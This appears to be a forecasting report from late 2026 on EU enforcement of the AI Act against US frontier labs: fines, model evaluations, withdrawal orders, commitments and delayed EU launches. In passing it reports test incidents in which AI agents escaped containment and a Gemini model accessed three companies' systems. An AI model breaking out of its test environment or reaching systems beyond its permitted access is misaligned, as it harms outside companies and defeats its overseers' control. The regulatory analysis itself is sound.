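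A larger fine would be easier to justify if a lab had known about a serious danger, ignored it and then misled the AI Office. Article 101 requires fines to be dissuasive, and a sum that a lab earns in a day or two would hardly deter it. In the Android case, the Commission imposed a fine of more than 4% of turnover for a breach it considered grave and long-lasting. If the Commission fines a US frontier lab by the late deadline, the chance that the fine reaches 1% of turnover is about 20–35%. The chance is lower for a fine by the early deadline, perhaps 10–25%, because a quick fine would more likely concern a bad answer to the AI Office than a safety failure.

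### Appeals and payment

Under the EU treaties, appealing a Commission fine does not suspend it unless the Court orders otherwise. In competition cases, the Commission usually gives a company three months to pay or to provide a bank guarantee for the full amount. A company that pays and later wins gets its money back with interest.

The Commission's implementing regulation for the AI Act allows five years to collect a fine, starting on the day the decision becomes final. That period is suspended if the Commission allows time to pay or a court suspends payment. A lab that provided a bank guarantee could therefore keep most of its cash for years, although it would pay the bank's fees and the guarantee might limit its borrowing.

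Appeals can take many years. In the Android case, the General Court cut Google's fine from €4.343 billion to €4.125 billion in 2022, four years after the Commission imposed it. The final appeal ended almost eight years after the fine, as the Court of Justice of the EU announced in a press release on 2 July 2026 (*Google Android*). Apple and Meta challenged their DMA fines in July 2025, and those cases were still pending in spring 2026.

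If a lab appealed a fine imposed in 2027 or 2028, the Court would be very unlikely to rule by the end of 2028, so an appeal should hardly affect the forecast.

### Estimates for a fine

The estimate for the late deadline depends on when the Commission opens a case, so it starts from the earlier estimates for opening proceedings.

| When proceedings open | Chance of opening then | Chance of a fine by the end of 2028 if they do | Contribution |
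|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of January 2027 | 50% | 15–25% | 7.5–12.5 points |
| February to June 2027 | 28% | 8–14% | 2.2–3.9 points |
| July 2027 or later | 14% | 1–4% | 0.1–0.6 points |

The total is 10–17%, or 11–21% after adding 1–4 points for bad answers. The final estimate, after rounding, is 10–20%. For the early deadline, the chance of an ordinary fine is about 0.5–2%, and bad answers add 0.5–2 points.

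Multiplying by the chance that a fine reaches 1% of turnover gives the second row of the table below. All ranges are the author's estimates as of early December 2026.

| Event | Early deadline (before 1 January 2028) | Late deadline (31 December 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission fines a US frontier lab any amount under the general-purpose AI rules | 1–4% | 10–20% |
| The Commission fines a US frontier lab at least 1% of its worldwide annual turnover | 0.1–1% | 2–7% |

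The Commission could also fine OpenAI under the DSA, because it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law on 31 August 2026. Such a fine could be twice as large as the AI Act allows, but it would not count as enforcement of the general-purpose AI rules.

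## Orders to restrict or withdraw a model, and binding commitments

Articles 92 and 93 of the AI Act give the Commission more direct ways than a fine to change how a lab tests, protects or sells a model. The Commission can use these powers without first opening the proceedings that a fine requires, but it has not yet publicly used them against a US lab.

### Testing a lab's model

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance, if the information it has demanded is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must consult the AI Board first but does not need the Board's consent. Inadequate replies from OpenAI or Anthropic to the autumn requests would therefore be enough to justify an evaluation.

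Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a model's source code, and the Commission's implementing regulation adds the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the system's state during a test. Evaluators can ask for every level of access that the lab gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the lab switch off logging, so the lab can't see which tests the evaluators ran. These rules have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

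A lab would strongly resist giving evaluators access to its weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. It could point out that the regulation requires access to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, and argue that evaluators can study most dangerous behaviour through an API.

The labs have so far avoided this argument by cooperating. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the Commission had any power to demand access. But one of the Commission's powers to order changes depends on a formal evaluation under Article 92, and nothing public suggests that ENISA's tests count as one.

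### The conditions in Article 93

The European Commission's text of Article 93 attaches a different condition to each step. All the orders must also be "necessary and appropriate".

| Step | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Order to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Order to mitigate a systemic risk | A formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level |
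| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
| Binding commitments | The provider of a systemic-risk model offers, during a structured dialogue, to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level |

The first row does not cover Article 55, which contains the safety duties. If the AI Office found a lab's risk assessment poor, it could not order a better one under the provision in that row. It would have to evaluate the model and order mitigation, negotiate commitments, or seek a fine.

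Withdrawal is the most severe order but has one of the lightest conditions. On the wording alone, the Commission could order a withdrawal without evaluating the model or finding that the lab had broken the law. In practice, the general EU principle of proportionality would require it to show that no milder measure would work. The recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation. These include written reasons and normally at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can act first in an emergency.

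The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. By analogy, withdrawing a model would stop the lab from supplying it to new customers, and recalling it would also cut off existing ones. The lab could do both within hours for a model offered through an API. Neither order would do much about a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A restriction can be narrower. Cornelißen notes that it might remove only certain versions or functions from the EU. The Commission could also, for example, let a lab sell a model only to vetted customers.

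### How commitments become binding

A structured dialogue is an optional stage before an order. It differs from the informal compliance dialogues that the AI Office already holds with providers. When the Commission makes a lab's commitments binding, it can also declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, with no finding that it broke the law. The comparison is close, but the penalties for breaking a commitment differ. Competition law expressly allows a fine, and in 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for failing to offer users a choice of browser as it had promised. The Future of Life Institute's list of grounds for fines under the AI Act includes ignoring an order under Article 93 but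 not breaking a commitment. If a lab breaks its commitments, the implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen the case, and the Commission could then pursue the original breach. It could also argue that breaking the commitments itself infringed the Act. Either way, a lab would risk less by breaking a commitment than Microsoft did.

### Urgent orders before a case opens

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation adds a faster route by letting the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The article sets no maximum duration for the measures.

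A lab could challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The DSA and EU competition legislation both provide for such measures, but the AI Act does not mention them for general-purpose models. The Commission created the power in a procedural regulation. The regulation cites only two provisions of the Act as its legal basis, and those let the Commission settle the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A lab would argue that a power to ban products goes well beyond such arrangements. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so an interim measure only lets it use that power earlier. This reply is reasonable, but no court has considered the question, and the lab could ask the General Court to suspend the order while it considers the challenge.

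The dispute over the research exemption also matters here, because there must be an apparent infringement. An order under Article 93 might be safer for the Commission in that respect, because it requires no infringement.

### What earlier restrictions show

European authorities have restricted AI products, but never under the AI Act. Most of the closest precedents come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and from the DSA.

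| Case | Law | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | GDPR | 31 Mar 2023 | Service returned on 28 Apr 2023 after OpenAI made changes | 28 days |
| TikTok Lite's rewards programme | DSA | 22 Apr 2024 | Binding commitment on 5 Aug 2024 to withdraw it from the EU for good | 105 days |
| X's use of EU posts to train Grok | GDPR | Early Aug 2024 | Undertaking on 8 Aug 2024, made permanent on 4 Sept | About a month |
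| DeepSeek in Italy | GDPR | 30 Jan 2025 | Block with no agreed end date | Months |
| X's transparency failures | DSA | Fine on 5 Dec 2025 | Compliance plan accepted on 15 July 2026 | 222 days |

The two Italian cases show how much a company's attitude can matter. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT 11 days after receiving a report of a data breach there. Its concerns included a lack of information for users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. On 11 April it set conditions for lifting the restriction. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI said it had met them before the 30 April deadline. According to the authority's press release, quoted in Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy’s demands*, OpenAI had expanded its information for Europeans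 and made it easier for them to exercise their rights.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took the opposite approach. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked it how it used personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it, and the Garante imposed its block on 30 January. The block was apparently still in place in June, when Berlin's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app in Germany.

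Both cases are only partly comparable to enforcement under the AI Act. In 2023 any national privacy authority could act against OpenAI, because the company had no European headquarters that would have put one authority in the lead. Under the AI Act, only the Commission can restrict a model. Blocking an app in one country is also less risky for a national authority than removing it from all 27 member states would be for the Commission.

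The Grok case is the best evidence that a negotiated commitment can change how a model is trained. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to the High Court in Dublin over its use of public posts to train Grok, and within days X agreed to stop using posts collected from EU users between 7 May and 1 August 2024. X later made the commitment permanent. An equivalent commitment under the AI Act would pass the development test if it demonstrably changed the training of a frontier model. But the Irish authority could point to specific data and privacy rights, whereas the AI Office would have to explain which risk a change in training was meant to reduce.

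The TikTok Lite case is the closest parallel for the procedure. The app rewarded people in France and Spain for watching videos, and the Commission feared that it was addictive, especially for children. When the Commission opened the case, it threatened to suspend the rewards programme as an interim measure. TikTok suspended the programme voluntarily two days later. The threat worked partly because the programme was new and TikTok could do without it, whereas a lab would defend its main model much harder.

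X's compliance plan shows how slow and limited a negotiated result can be. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) lists a better advertising repository and easier access to public data for researchers. National regulators, consulted through the European Board for Digital Services, considered the plan insufficient because its audit measures were weak. The Commission accepted it anyway, after clarifying several points. X has six months to carry it out, which takes the process to January 2027, more than three years after the case opened. X drew up the plan after a decision that it had broken the law, so the plan is more like an agreed remedy than a settlement. The AI Act has no equivalent procedure for models.

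A competition case against Meta is a better guide to interim measures. In October 2025 Meta changed its rules so that only its own AI assistant could operate on WhatsApp. The Commission opened an investigation in December, according to EUbusiness' *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals says EU*, and formally set out its objections in February and April. On 9 June 2026, about six months after opening the investigation, it ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* describes the burden of proof as fairly high, and Houthoff's *A rare show of force* stresses that the Commission rarely uses such orders. The Commission could move faster against a dangerous model, but it would still need evidence that could withstand an immediate court challenge.

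### Why commitments are likelier than a withdrawal

Removing a model from the EU market would do little to prevent the incidents that currently worry the Commission, in which agents escaped during tests on the labs' own systems. An agent in California can attack a European company whether or not Europeans can buy the model, so a lab could argue that withdrawal is not an appropriate measure. Better containment during tests would address the risk directly.

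The AI Office's questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring suggest what it would ask for. According to Constantin, the office asks in its security questions whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A lab could commit to measures in each of these areas, and OpenAI and Anthropic have probably taken some of them already.

A withdrawal would also hurt European customers. Companies across the EU have built the leading American models into their own products, and even a short interruption would break some of those products. European security teams would lose tools that attackers elsewhere could still use. The Commission would have to weigh this damage when it assessed proportionality, and the affected companies would press it to do so.

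Commitments suit both sides. The lab avoids a finding that it broke the law, which customers and investors might use against it. The Commission gets a result without having to win the argument over the research exemption.

Formal commitments may not come soon, however. A lab willing to make a change can do so during an informal dialogue, and the Commission may then see no need for a legal decision. The Commission may also want a ruling on what the Act requires, which a settlement would not provide. Commitments under Article 93 must mitigate a systemic risk, so they can't settle a dispute about copyright or a missing training-data summary.

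### What could make an order plausible

The argument against withdrawal would weaken if a model already on sale caused serious harm in the EU. Suppose criminals used a newly released model to shut down hospitals in several countries, and the lab could not reliably block such attacks. Every day of sales would add to the risk. The Commission would probably first ask the lab to suspend the relevant functions, and most labs would agree within hours. An order would become likely only if the lab refused or its fix failed.

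Refusing to give the Commission access to a model could also lead to an order to restrict or withdraw it. According to Agence Europe, Commission vice-president Virkkunen said before the powers took effect that access would become mandatory "where necessary". The Commission can fine a lab that refuses, but it still wouldn't know whether the model is safe. If it had other evidence of danger, it could argue that it had to restrict a model it couldn't test. DeepSeek's experience in Italy suggests that an authority moves fastest when a company denies that the law applies to it.

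OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to behave that way, since both signed the Code of Practice and gave ENISA access. The risk is probably higher for a lab with a worse relationship with Brussels, such as xAI or Meta. Cornelißen seems right that a recall is unlikely but no longer unthinkable.

### Can an order reach a model used only inside a US lab?

The Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the EU market. If a lab uses an unreleased model only for its own research in California, the Commission could block a future European release, but an order to restrict, withdraw or recall the model would not stop the lab from using it.

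The AI Office might still have some power over how the lab uses an unreleased model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases to the public may still fall under the Act. The argument is strongest when the lab uses the model in Europe or to deliver a service to Europeans. It is also fairly strong for an unreleased version of a model that Europeans can already use, because the Commission's guidelines treat the two versions as one model. In that case, the AI Office could demand access to the unreleased version and, after an evaluation, order the lab to reduce the risk.

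The Commission has a weak legal basis for acting on a separate model that stays in California, because the lab has not placed it on the EU market. A lab could accept that the Act covers its released models and still refuse to discuss the others. The Commission could not send inspectors to San Francisco, so it would have to rely on fines and on the value to the lab of its European business. A court might not uphold a fine if the Act didn't cover the model.

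Commitments could avoid this problem, because the lab would agree to them. For example, a commitment to isolate all cybersecurity tests from the internet would be hard to limit to models that later reach Europe, since a lab often doesn't know which ones will when it runs the tests. Labs also tend to run their research as a single operation. A commitment to the Commission could therefore change work in California that the Commission could not lawfully order the lab to change. The Commission would only have to link the commitment to a systemic risk at EU level.

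### Estimates for commitments and orders

DSA cases give a starting estimate of the chance of binding commitments, since the procedure is similar. The Commission has opened 16 DSA cases and made commitments binding in four, after about 3.5 months (TikTok Lite), 15 months (AliExpress), 21.5 months (TikTok's advertising repository) and 31 months (Meta). By the same method as for fines, an estimated 71% of cases (14/15 × 10/11 × 5/6) still have no binding commitments after two years. The chance of binding commitments is therefore about 7% within one year and 29% within two.

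If the Commission pursues both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chance that at least one of them makes binding commitments is higher, perhaps 10% within a year and 40% within two. Google could be a third candidate, since it disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the Commission may start late or not at all, and informal promises may satisfy it. These possibilities lower the estimate to 3–8% by the early deadline and 15–28% by the late one.

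Most commitments would not be material. Of the four DSA examples, only TikTok Lite's removed a product feature. The others mainly concerned transparency, monitoring and the reporting of illegal content. A lab's promise to isolate its tests and report incidents faster would improve safety but would not pass the development test on its own. A set of commitments has about a 20–35% chance of passing one of the tests. Commitments made in the final months before a deadline would come too late to meet the 90-day threshold.

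Orders are rarer. The Commission is not known to have imposed an interim measure in any of the 16 DSA cases, which total about 24 years of investigation. Treating zero events as half an event, a common correction, gives a rate of about 2% per case per year. At that rate, two cases running from January 2027 would have about a 4% chance of producing an order by the early deadline and 8% by the late one. The ranges below also allow for cases that never open, a serious incident, and orders over copyright or missing documents. About 40–60% of orders would be material. An order to publish a better training-data summary, for example, would not be.

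All ranges are the author's estimates as of early December 2026.

| Event | Early deadline (before 1 January 2028) | Late deadline (31 December 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission makes a US frontier lab's commitments binding | 3–8% | 15–28% |
| Such commitments pass the development or availability test | 0.5–2% | 3–9% |
| The Commission issues an Article 93 order or interim measure against a US frontier model | 1–4% | 4–9% |
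| Such an order or measure passes the development or availability test | 0.3–2% | 1–5% |

A decision demanding access to a model does not count as an order here, but it would be a warning sign. If the Commission announced a formal evaluation of a US model in 2027, the estimates for mitigation orders and for commitments should both rise, since the lab would have more reason to negotiate before the results came in.

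## Whether labs keep models and features out of the EU

A lab can decide to launch a model late in the EU, or not at all, even if the Commission hasn't ordered it off the market. American companies have done this with AI products since 2023. When someone has named a law as the cause, it has usually been privacy or competition law. No known case has yet involved the rules for general-purpose models.

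### The record since 2023

For each product, the table gives the day ordinary users in the United States could first use it and the day the company first offered it in an EU country. Most dates come from the companies' launch announcements. The launches in the last five rows reached the EU on time.

| Product | US date | EU date | Days of delay | Law blamed | Who blamed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
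| Google Bard | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 64 | Privacy law | Irish data protection regulator |
| Claude app | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 308 | None named | – |
| Meta AI assistant | 27 Sept 2023 (beta) | 20 Mar 2025 | 540 | Privacy law | Meta |
| Google AI Overviews | 14 May 2024 | 26 Mar 2025 | 316 | None named | – |
| ChatGPT Advanced Voice | 24 Sept 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | 28 | AI Act, but not the model rules | Outside lawyers |
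| Llama 3.2 multimodal models | 25 Sept 2024 | Licence excludes EU users | No end | Privacy law | Meta |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhone | 28 Oct 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 154 | DMA | Apple |
| OpenAI Sora | 9 Dec 2024 | 28 Feb 2025 | 81 | None named | – |
| Llama 4 | 5 Apr 2025 | Licence excludes EU users | No end | Privacy law | Meta, in an earlier statement |
| Google AI Mode | 20 May 2025 | 7 Oct 2025 | 140 | None named | – |
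| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | With iOS 27, 2026 | No date as of June 2026 | Unknown | DMA | Apple |
| Meta's Muse agent | 8 Sept 2026 | 7 Dec 2026 | 90 | None known | – |
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Same day | 0 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus, through the API | 4 Mar 2024 | Same day | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Same day | 0 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 | 18 Nov 2025 | Same day | 0 | – | – |
| Muse Spark | 8 Apr 2026 | Same day | 0 | – | – |

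Of the 12 late or missing products, four delays have been blamed on privacy law, two on the DMA and one on another part of the AI Act. Nobody is known to have blamed a particular law on the record for the other five. None of the 12 counts as a delay caused by the general-purpose AI rules.

The measured delay can depend on the starting date. Google opened a waiting list for Bard in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, and counting from that day would make the European delay 114 days instead of 64.

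Meta's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, are the clearest case of a lab keeping a model out of the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta still planned to release them in Britain, which has almost the same privacy law. Meta complained about how long EU regulators took to interpret the law.

The one piece of evidence linking these delays to the AI Act is weak. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked OpenAI's delays to the Act in November 2024, nine months before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The delay to Advanced Voice also lasted only 28 days.

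The most recent case is Muse, a Meta agent that carries out tasks such as booking travel. *Meet Muse* (Meta, 2026) announced its EU launch on 7 December, exactly 90 days after the US launch. If Meta had blamed the model rules for the whole delay, this would have been the first event to pass the availability test. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Muse had reached Britain only two weeks before the EU. Britain has no AI Act, so the Act probably explains little of the delay. *Meta launches Muse in the EU* (Hutchinson, 2026) mentions continuing concerns about privacy and the agent's access to user data.

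### How often models arrive late

The table can't show how common delays are, because delayed products attract more attention than punctual ones. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives a better estimate. It examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and found that 11% reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, about 26%.

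The researchers attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. The 68 seem to count the two markets separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to roughly 68. Data protection law was the main barrier, and they found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Delays became rarer over time. Between January and May 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU.

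This evidence ends before the Commission could fine anyone, and Figueiredo (2026) reports the researchers' caution that enforcement could create new barriers. The releases since August 2025 are still informative because the duties already applied. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) observed that OpenAI released GPT-5 in the EU days after the duties took effect and that Google followed with Gemini 3 in November. Meta had refused to sign the Code of Practice, but its training-data summary for Muse Spark (Meta, 2026) gives 8 April as the date it placed the model on the EU market, the same day Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported the launch.

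There is less evidence about later models. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which tracks the summaries that providers must publish, lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.5, so both are probably on the EU market. The table omits four major launches of late 2026 (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4) because it is not established when ordinary EU customers first had access to them. No lab is known to have delayed any of the four in the EU because of the AI Act.

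Labs now release some of their most capable models only to selected customers. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic's first partners. The availability test excludes such previews, so if labs release more of their best models this way, Europeans could wait longer for them without the delay counting under the test.

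### What a lab gains and loses by waiting

A lab that delays a product in the EU loses sales there. In return, it may avoid some compliance costs and reduce its risk of a fine. Waiting pays for as long as the lost profit is smaller than these savings:

break-even delay in days = (compliance cost avoided + expected penalty avoided) ÷ EU profit lost per day

The example below compares two invented labs. All the inputs are assumptions, though the $30 billion turnover is close to the illustrative 2026 figure for Anthropic used in the estimate of fines. The consumer lab holds back a new chatbot feature, but Europeans can still use the rest of the app. The business lab holds back its best model, and its customers, who pay by usage, can move their work to a rival's.

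| | Consumer lab | Business lab |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| EU share of turnover | 15% | 15% |
| Share of EU sales lost while waiting | 5% | 30% |
| Profit on each dollar of lost sales | 50 cents | 50 cents |
| EU profit lost per day | $0.31 million | $1.85 million |
| Compliance cost avoided | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected penalty avoided | $15 million | $15 million |
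| Break-even delay | 81 days | 14 days |

The expected penalty is based on the assumption that launching at once would add five percentage points to the chance of a fine of 1% of turnover ($300 million). The compliance cost is low because most of the work is the same whenever the lab launches. Waiting saves only the cost of rushing the work or building a temporary European version.

For the business lab, a 90-day delay would cost about $166 million. The delay would make financial sense only if launching immediately raised the chance of the maximum fine by about 17 percentage points, or the chance of a 1% fine by about 52 points. Both increases are far larger than the 2–7% chance estimated earlier that the Commission fines any US frontier lab at least 1% of turnover by the end of 2028. A lab that sells mainly to businesses therefore has little financial reason to withhold its main model for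 90 days.

The consumer lab is much closer to the threshold. If the feature were free at first and its absence reduced EU sales by only 2%, the break-even delay would rise to 203 days.

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in 2024, developers in the EU could use the model through the API on the same day as Americans, but the web app didn't reach the EU until 71 days later. Most of the longest delays in the table also involve consumer products.

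The calculation assumes that every day of delay costs the same, which probably understates the loss for a frontier model. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argues that labs earn their margins in the few months before a newer model overtakes theirs. Ball was writing about delays caused by the US government, but the argument applies equally to Europe. If a model is competitive for six months, a 90-day delay takes up about half of that time.

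A lab can also launch on time and comply poorly. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab found 39 training-data summaries and believed another 20 were missing. It gave most of those it assessed a C for transparency and concluded that providers mostly treated the summaries as a formality. A lab loses very little by launching with a thin summary as long as the Commission doesn't penalise it. A fine for a poor summary would probably lead labs to write better ones, since that is much cheaper than giving up European sales.

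The calculation leaves out two possible reasons for a longer delay. The Commission might ask for something a lab would refuse to provide however much money was at stake, such as access to its weights. A lab might also fear that a concession in Europe would become a worldwide standard. Either concern could outweigh the money if the Commission took a strict position on safety.

### Which duties fall away

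The duties for a model begin when the provider places it on the EU market. A lab that never does so need not write the technical file, publish a training-data summary or carry out the risk assessment for that model. The main uncertainties concern internal use and the Commission's view that a lab must notify it of a systemic-risk model during development.

A lab that withholds one model from the EU still has duties for its other models there. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their next models out of Europe and still face a case over the summer's incidents, because both already had systemic-risk models on the EU market. The Commission can also fine a lab for an earlier breach after the lab has withdrawn the model. If a withheld model is a later version of one already on sale, the Commission may treat the two as the same model.

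Withholding a feature has even less effect on these duties. Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market in April but did not offer the Muse agent, which runs on it, until December. Withholding the agent could help with privacy law or with the Act's rules for AI systems, but Meta's duties for the model applied throughout. A lab that blamed the model rules for a missing feature would therefore have to explain what difference they made, unless the feature needed a new model.

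The Future of Life Institute argues that a lab that withholds a model from the EU could still be subject to the rules if another company builds the model into a product and sells it there. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines largely support this view. They treat the lab as the model's provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU, including inside other companies' products. If the lab has done so, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the model's provider.

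That company would have difficulty meeting the duties because it didn't train the model and may not know what data the lab used or how the lab tested for dangerous capabilities. Most companies would probably choose a different model for their European customers. A lab's decision to withhold a model could therefore remove other companies' products from the EU too.

The Llama licences only partly exclude the EU. They deny the multimodal models to individuals and companies based there, but allow Europeans to use finished products that contain them. An American company could build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in France. Meta would then have a weak claim under the guidelines to have excluded the EU market, and could still count as the provider. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta released this more recent model under Apache 2.0, a standard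 open-source licence that doesn't exclude any country.

Labs could also withdraw older models from Europe around 2 August 2027, when the grace period for those models ends. A lab may prefer retiring a 2024 model to documenting it. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the guidelines reduce this pressure, because a provider doesn't have to retrain an old model where that is impossible or disproportionate. The provider must still disclose and justify the gaps. Few models from before August 2025 will still be frontier models in 2027, so retiring them would not pass the availability test.

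### How withholding changes the forecast

If a lab keeps a model out of the EU, the Commission has one fewer model to investigate, restrict or cite in a fine, which makes a material constraint less likely. But the withholding itself counts as a material constraint if the lab holds the model back for 90 days and blames the general-purpose AI rules.

Suppose a lab expects the AI Office to reject its risk assessment for a new model and launches only in the United States. The Commission cannot then order the lab to withdraw a model it never released in the EU. A fine over that model also becomes less likely, although the lab could still be fined over its other models. If the lab announces that the AI Act is the reason, the forecast resolves as yes after the 90 days, even without a Commission decision.

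If the lab withholds a model from the EU without giving a reason, a yes becomes less likely. The Commission has one fewer model to enforce the rules against, and the judge has no evidence on the record that the rules kept it out. The forecast would then leave out a substantial effect of the rules on Europeans. This could easily happen, because companies often say only that a product is coming to more countries later.

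### Are threats to leave only bargaining?

Companies have threatened to leave Europe before. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the planned AI Act but could stop operating in the EU if that proved impossible. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Meta warned investors in early 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe because of restrictions on data transfers to the United States, but both services stayed.

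The finances also make a complete exit implausible. Each lab in the example above would earn about $2.25 billion a year in the EU if the 50% profit margin applied to all its sales there. The maximum fine would be $900 million, so even a lab certain to receive it would lose only about 146 days of EU profit. Fines could recur, but a lab that left would lose its EU profit every year.

Withholding a single product costs a company less than leaving the EU entirely, so it is a more believable threat. Apple's dispute over Siri AI shows how a delay can be both a bargaining tactic and a response to a real legal problem. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no timeline. Nicolas (2026) reported in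 *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* that critics saw the unusually sharp announcement as a deliberate attempt to pressure the EU.

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac and Vision Pro. The relevant DMA duties cover the iPhone and iPad but not those devices, so Apple withheld the product only where the disputed law applied. That supports its claim that the law was a real obstacle, but it doesn't show that Apple's proposals were reasonable or that the company couldn't have complied at an acceptable cost.

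CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found that many European policymakers were similarly suspicious of Google, Apple and Meta, believing that they were slowing their launches to make a political point. The companies said they were being prudent. The European consumer organisation BEUC opposes relaxing the rules in response to the delays. It says companies should make products comply before they reach the market, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

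Labs continued to launch their main models in Europe in 2025 and 2026, while the EU was deciding whether to amend the AI Act. Withholding models then would have been a good opportunity to gain leverage against the law. Meta had the most obvious motive, since it had publicly rejected the Code of Practice, but it still launched Muse Spark there on the first day. This suggests that the labs valued European sales more than leverage, although they had less reason to withhold anything before the Commission could impose fines.

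A threat to withhold a model or feature from the EU does not affect the forecast unless the lab carries it out. The withholding can then count even if the lab's motive is to win concessions, because the attribution rule accepts the company's statement unless its own documents contradict it. A lab that wanted to weaken the Act would also have more reason to blame it publicly. Bargaining therefore makes it somewhat more likely that a lab will withhold something and cite the Act as the reason, even though most threats to leave are not carried out.

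### Estimates for attributed withholding

Seven of the cases in the table involved a US frontier lab and lasted at least 90 days: the Claude app, Meta AI, AI Overviews, both Llama releases, AI Mode and the Muse agent. Three of the seven began between the start of 2025 and early December 2026, a rate of about 1.6 a year. A long delay has to begin by 3 October 2027 to count by the early deadline, or by 3 October 2028 to count by the late one. At the recent rate, about 1.3 long delays would begin in time for the early deadline and about 2.9 for the late one.

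The general-purpose AI rules would add at least 90 days to perhaps 8–15% of those delays. They are not known to have done so yet, but only Muse's delay began after the duties started to apply. The share is low because privacy law and the DMA remain more common obstacles to consumer products, and holding back a feature rarely avoids the model rules. But it is above zero because the Commission can now impose fines and may soon open its first cases.

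The company or the Commission would also have to name the rules on the record. Meta blamed privacy law in three of the seven long delays, and no company is known to have named a law in the other four. A 25–40% chance that either would name the rules seems reasonable. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 2–6% chance that any one long delay would count.

All ranges are the author's estimates as of early December 2026.

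| Event | Early deadline (before 1 January 2028) | Late deadline (31 December 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| A US frontier lab chooses to withhold a frontier model or major feature from the EU for at least 90 days, and the lab or the Commission attributes this to the general-purpose AI rules | 3–8% | 6–16% |

The most likely case is a consumer product that depends on a new model, from a lab already in dispute with the AI Office. The first sign would probably be a launch announcement with a US date but no EU date. If the lab also named the AI Act as the reason, the chance of a 90-day delay would be far above these ranges. A company or regulator linked five products in the table to a particular law, not counting Siri AI, whose delay is unknown. Four of the five took more than 90 days to reach the EU or never did.

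## US pressure, European politics and the AI Office's capacity

Most of the estimates so far are based on how the Commission has treated online platforms. A case against an AI lab could turn out differently because of US or European politics, or because the AI Office has too few staff. These factors should change the estimates only where they differ from those in the platform cases.

### What Washington has threatened

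In February 2025, a month after returning to office, President Trump signed a memorandum against foreign fines and rules aimed at American technology companies. US threats since then have often followed individual fines.

| Date | US step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | The US Trade Representative threatens fees or restrictions on European service companies | EU lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives |
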